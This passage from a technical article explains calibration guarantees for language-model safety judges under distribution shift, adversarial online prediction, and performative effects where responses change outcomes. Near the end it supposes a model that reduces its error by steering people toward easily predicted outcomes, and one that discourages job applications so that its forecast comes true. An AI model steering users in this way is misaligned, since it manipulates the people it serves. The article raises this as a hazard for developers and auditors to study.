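Suppose that 10% of responses are harmful in both languages, and that a judge catches 90% of them in English and 50% in Hindi, with no false alarms. On the test mix, it catches 82% of harmful responses overall. In real use it flags 7% of all responses, and dividing by 0.82 gives an estimated harm rate of 8.5% instead of 10%. A judge that outputs probabilities calibrated within each language would give 10% for either mix.

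The guarantee fails for prompts that hardly appeared in testing. If an attack made up one test prompt in a million and later makes up 1% of prompts in use, w is 10,000 for that attack. An error limit of 0.01 then becomes 100, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1.

Developers can also recalibrate for the new prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a filter for false claims in answers to medical questions. The researchers set its thresholds on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. They reduced the problems caused by this mismatch by estimating how the two sets differed and resampling the easy set to resemble the hard one. This method requires a sample of the new prompts but no labels for them.

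### Guarantees that need constant feedback

Online algorithms drop the assumption of a fixed distribution altogether. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes the protocol:

1. The learner commits to a rule for making predictions.
2. An adversary who knows the rule chooses an input and an outcome.
3. The learner sees the outcome and updates the rule.

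One algorithm for this game, K29, adds up the errors on past cases that resemble the new one, where each error is the outcome minus the prediction, y − p. It judges resemblance by both the input and the prediction, so the sum depends on the new prediction it is considering. K29 chooses a prediction that makes the sum zero. If the sum is positive even at a prediction of 1, which means that similar predictions have been too low, it predicts 1. If the sum is negative even at 0, it predicts 0. Either way, no outcome can push the accumulated error further in its current direction. After T rounds, the total error on a group is at most about √T, so the average error shrinks towards zero as T grows.

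*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that multicalibration takes about ε⁻³ examples whether the data come from a fixed distribution or an adversary. Plain calibration is strictly harder against an adversary.

The main difficulty is getting feedback, because the algorithm has to see the outcome after each prediction, and most of a language model's responses never receive a reliable label. Suppose human reviewers label a random 1% of a million responses, and users can't tell which. The algorithm then learns from 10,000 rounds instead of a million, and its average error is around 1% instead of 0.1%, ignoring constants. An automated judge could label every response, but the labels would include the judge's errors. The guarantee also applies only to average error over time, so the first successful use of a new attack counts as one error among a million.

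Banks face milder versions of both difficulties. Applicants learn what lenders look for, a loan can take years to repay, and a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Responses that change what happens next

A forecast can change the outcome it describes. If a school predicts that a student will fail and therefore assigns a tutor, the student may pass. Researchers call such predictions performative. In Perdomo's version of the theory, the probability of an outcome can depend in any way on the input x and the prediction p.

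It isn't obvious that a predictor can be calibrated when outcomes react to it. In Perdomo's example there are no inputs, and the outcome is 1 with probability

p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

Every prediction is 0.01 away from the true probability. But a predictor that outputs 0.5 half the time and slightly more than 0.5 otherwise is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

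Perdomo proves that a randomised predictor can always satisfy multicalibration in this setting. The proof uses the online game, whose guarantee holds even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the prediction. The guarantee therefore also holds if the outcome reacts to the prediction. The developer runs the game for T rounds on real people, then makes the prediction for each new case with one of the T prediction rules, chosen at random.

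However, a calibrated predictor may still be a bad one. In the example, predicting about 0.5 has an average squared error of 1/4, the highest of any prediction. Always predicting 0 makes the outcome 0 in 99% of cases, for an error of 0.01. The calibrated predictor passes every test on the data its predictions helped produce, because those tests don't measure what would have happened under a different prediction.

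A language model can have the same effect. If it tells people that their job applications would probably fail, some won't apply and so won't get the job, which confirms the forecast. An audit of the model's honesty that compared its forecasts with events would find nothing wrong. Reducing error is also an unsafe goal, since a model could do it by steering people towards whatever is easiest to predict. The developer has to decide which outcomes are good for the user, because calibration can't determine that.

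To choose a good response, a system must estimate what each possible response would lead to. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) studies how to do this for systems that choose from a finite set of predictions. Multiaccuracy extends efficiently to this setting, but the obvious versions of multicalibration become exponentially more complex as the number of possible predictions grows. A language model can write far too many responses for either approach to treat each one as a separate option.

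A developer can make the problem manageable by comparing a few kinds of response in a randomised trial. For example, a model could respond to a worrying symptom with a direct answer, an answer with a warning, or advice to see a doctor. The developer would need about 960 users per option to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share who later get appropriate care. Finding out what those users did is the hard part, because the conversation doesn't record it.

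Generated text and predictions both influence outcomes, differing only in degree. A bank's prediction, for example, affects repayment when the bank charges a risky borrower more interest. But the multigroup results assume that predictions can change only the outcomes, not the inputs, and in a conversation each response also shapes the user's next prompt. A developer can get around this within one conversation by treating the opening prompt as the input and everything after it as a single output to score. That doesn't address longer-lasting changes, such as a user coming to trust the model and asking it about more serious matters.
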